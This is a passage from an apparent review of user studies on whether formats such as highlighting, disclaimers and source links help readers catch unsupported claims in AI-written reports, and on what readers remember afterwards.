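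No format significantly improved this ratio for the jars under any of the researchers' three definitions of "following advice". The disclaimer therefore produced the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons (*p* = .04), which could easily be chance. Even if the effect is real, people may start to ignore a disclaimer they see every day, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge.

On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more on average when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had chosen well. Taken separately, only the uncertainty highlighting group showed a significant difference. Highlighting also took people longer to read and lowered their opinion of the advice. Implicit answers took longer still, nearly doubling the relative time people spent on advice about the jars. The disclaimer added very little time.

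These results are weak evidence about unsupported claims in particular, because the advice cited no sources. Uncertainty highlighting marks words the model gave a low probability, whether or not a source supports them. A model could easily give "ridership rose by a third" a high probability, since the claim is plausible and fits the preceding text.

Other research on general warnings is also discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. But in a study by Cabrera and others, descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Reports could carry a similar warning that cited pages are usually on the right subject but often don't support the claim. Reviewers would at least know what to look for, but the warning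 would need its own test.

### What readers make of unmarked text

Highlighting some of the text also affects how readers see the rest, and the formats above use opposite conventions. In Traceable Text, colour marks phrases that have a matching passage, so a phrase without colour deserves suspicion. In InkSync's audit view, yellow marks new information that the AI added, so text without colour seems safer. A reader used to one system could badly misread the other.

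Readers can reasonably trust unmarked text more after a checker has flagged other claims. Suppose a report has 40 claims, ten of them unsupported, and a checker correctly flags eight. Only two of the 32 unmarked claims are unsupported, so the share of unsupported claims is about 6 per cent in the unmarked text, compared with 25 per cent in the whole report. But those two were the hardest for the checker to detect, and readers now have less reason to look for them.

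None of these experiments measured whether readers attribute unsupported claims to nearby genuine sources. *HoT* shows that highlights can make people accept more wrong answers, but its participants judged each answer as a whole, so we can't tell whether they trusted the highlighted facts too much or stopped reading the text between them. Sarkar and colleagues worry that readers who see a claim labelled "supported" may not ask how the source supports it, but this hasn't been tested either.

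The Port Ellery paragraph would make a simple test. One group could read it without warnings, and a second could read it with a warning on the follow-up study but none on the ridership sentence. If the second group believed the ridership figure more than the first did, the warning would have made the unmarked error more convincing. A third group could see both sentences marked as having no source, to show how much a complete set of warnings helps.

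### Memory after the page is closed

Almost all of these experiments tested people while they could still see the text. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also tested what people remembered afterwards. Clicking a sentence in its interface splits the sentence into single claims. The reader can see how many passages support or contradict each claim, read the passages, and open them in the original papers. If a passage relies on another paper, the reader can usually open an excerpt from that paper too.

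Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical students, spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for a claim with this interface, and ten minutes reviewing a different claim with a chatbot that answered questions about the cited papers. After each task they rewrote the claim without looking at the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 when students had used the new interface and 2.87 when they had used the chatbot. The new versions were also more accurate and more faithful to the evidence.

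The students then saw ten pieces of evidence and said whether each had appeared in the sources. They answered 51.3 per cent correctly after using the new interface and 17.3 per cent after using the chatbot, with "I don't recall" counting as wrong. The choice of questions could explain much of this gap, because the researchers took the evidence from the new interface's list. This objection applies less to the grades.

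Some of the ten items had not appeared in the sources. Even with the new interface, students tested minutes after reading correctly said so only 46.7 per cent of the time. The officer writing a memo would have to make the same kind of judgement a week after reading, when deciding whether the city's evaluation gave a ridership figure. The test doesn't fully measure source memory, because it asked only whether the evidence had appeared, not which paper it came from.

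The interface should still help with overstated claims. An officer who has seen that a third of shopkeepers reported a fall is more likely to remember a mixed result than "no lost trade". The ridership sentence would have an empty list of evidence, and the students never had to review such a claim.

For the other formats, any benefit to memory can only be inferred. Readers who see a "no source" mark but don't act on it might forget it as quickly as people forgot the labels in Bell and colleagues' experiments, mostly within about ten minutes. If the mark leads someone to delete the sentence, later readers won't see the claim and so can't misremember it. InkSync's warnings and audit could therefore protect memory as well as immediate judgement, provided that someone corrects the text before it circulates. Passages and phrase links would do the same only if the reviewer removed the errors that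 these formats exposed.

### How closely the tests resemble reviewing a report

| Study | Readers | What they checked | Tested from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | 162 adults online | 15 short answers about three news articles | No |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues, phrase links | 20 people, mostly from a patient and family council | Summaries of about 150 words | No |
| *HoT* | 63 students | Ten answers to set problems | No |
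| *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* | 90 people per experiment, in data-related jobs | Ten statements | No |
| *Beyond the Chat* | 35 people, mainly office and other knowledge workers | Emails of 100 to 400 words | No |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 26 researchers | AI-written text in two editing tasks | No |
| Bo and colleagues | 400 adults online | Advice on four questions | No |
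| Kambhamettu and colleagues, attribution gradients | 15 students | One claim in each of two tasks | Yes, soon afterwards |

The researchers who took part in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study most resemble professional reviewers, since they were working with scientific papers and had to produce usable text. For this group, a detailed format lowered trust but had no measurable effect on behaviour. The larger improvements came from shorter tasks in which people knew they were supposed to judge particular claims.

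Unlike participants in these tasks, a reviewer of a longer report must choose what to check, keep track of many sources and stay attentive for hours. In preparing the medical summaries, clinicians took 10 to 25 minutes to check one summary of about 150 words and its links against a note of about 300. At that rate, a 6,000-word report would take between seven and 17 hours, even if every source were as short as that note. Single sessions with short texts can't show whether a format that saves a minute on one question would save much more time over a whole report, or whether readers would stop using it after the first few pages.

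The participants also had reason to expect errors, because they were judging accuracy or using an assistant that was often wrong. The council officer, by contrast, may open the report expecting to use it. In these experiments, readers never had to say where an uncited, unsupported claim came from when it appeared beside a properly cited one. The results show that some formats help people reject wrong claims, but not that any format stops readers from crediting the ridership figure to the city.
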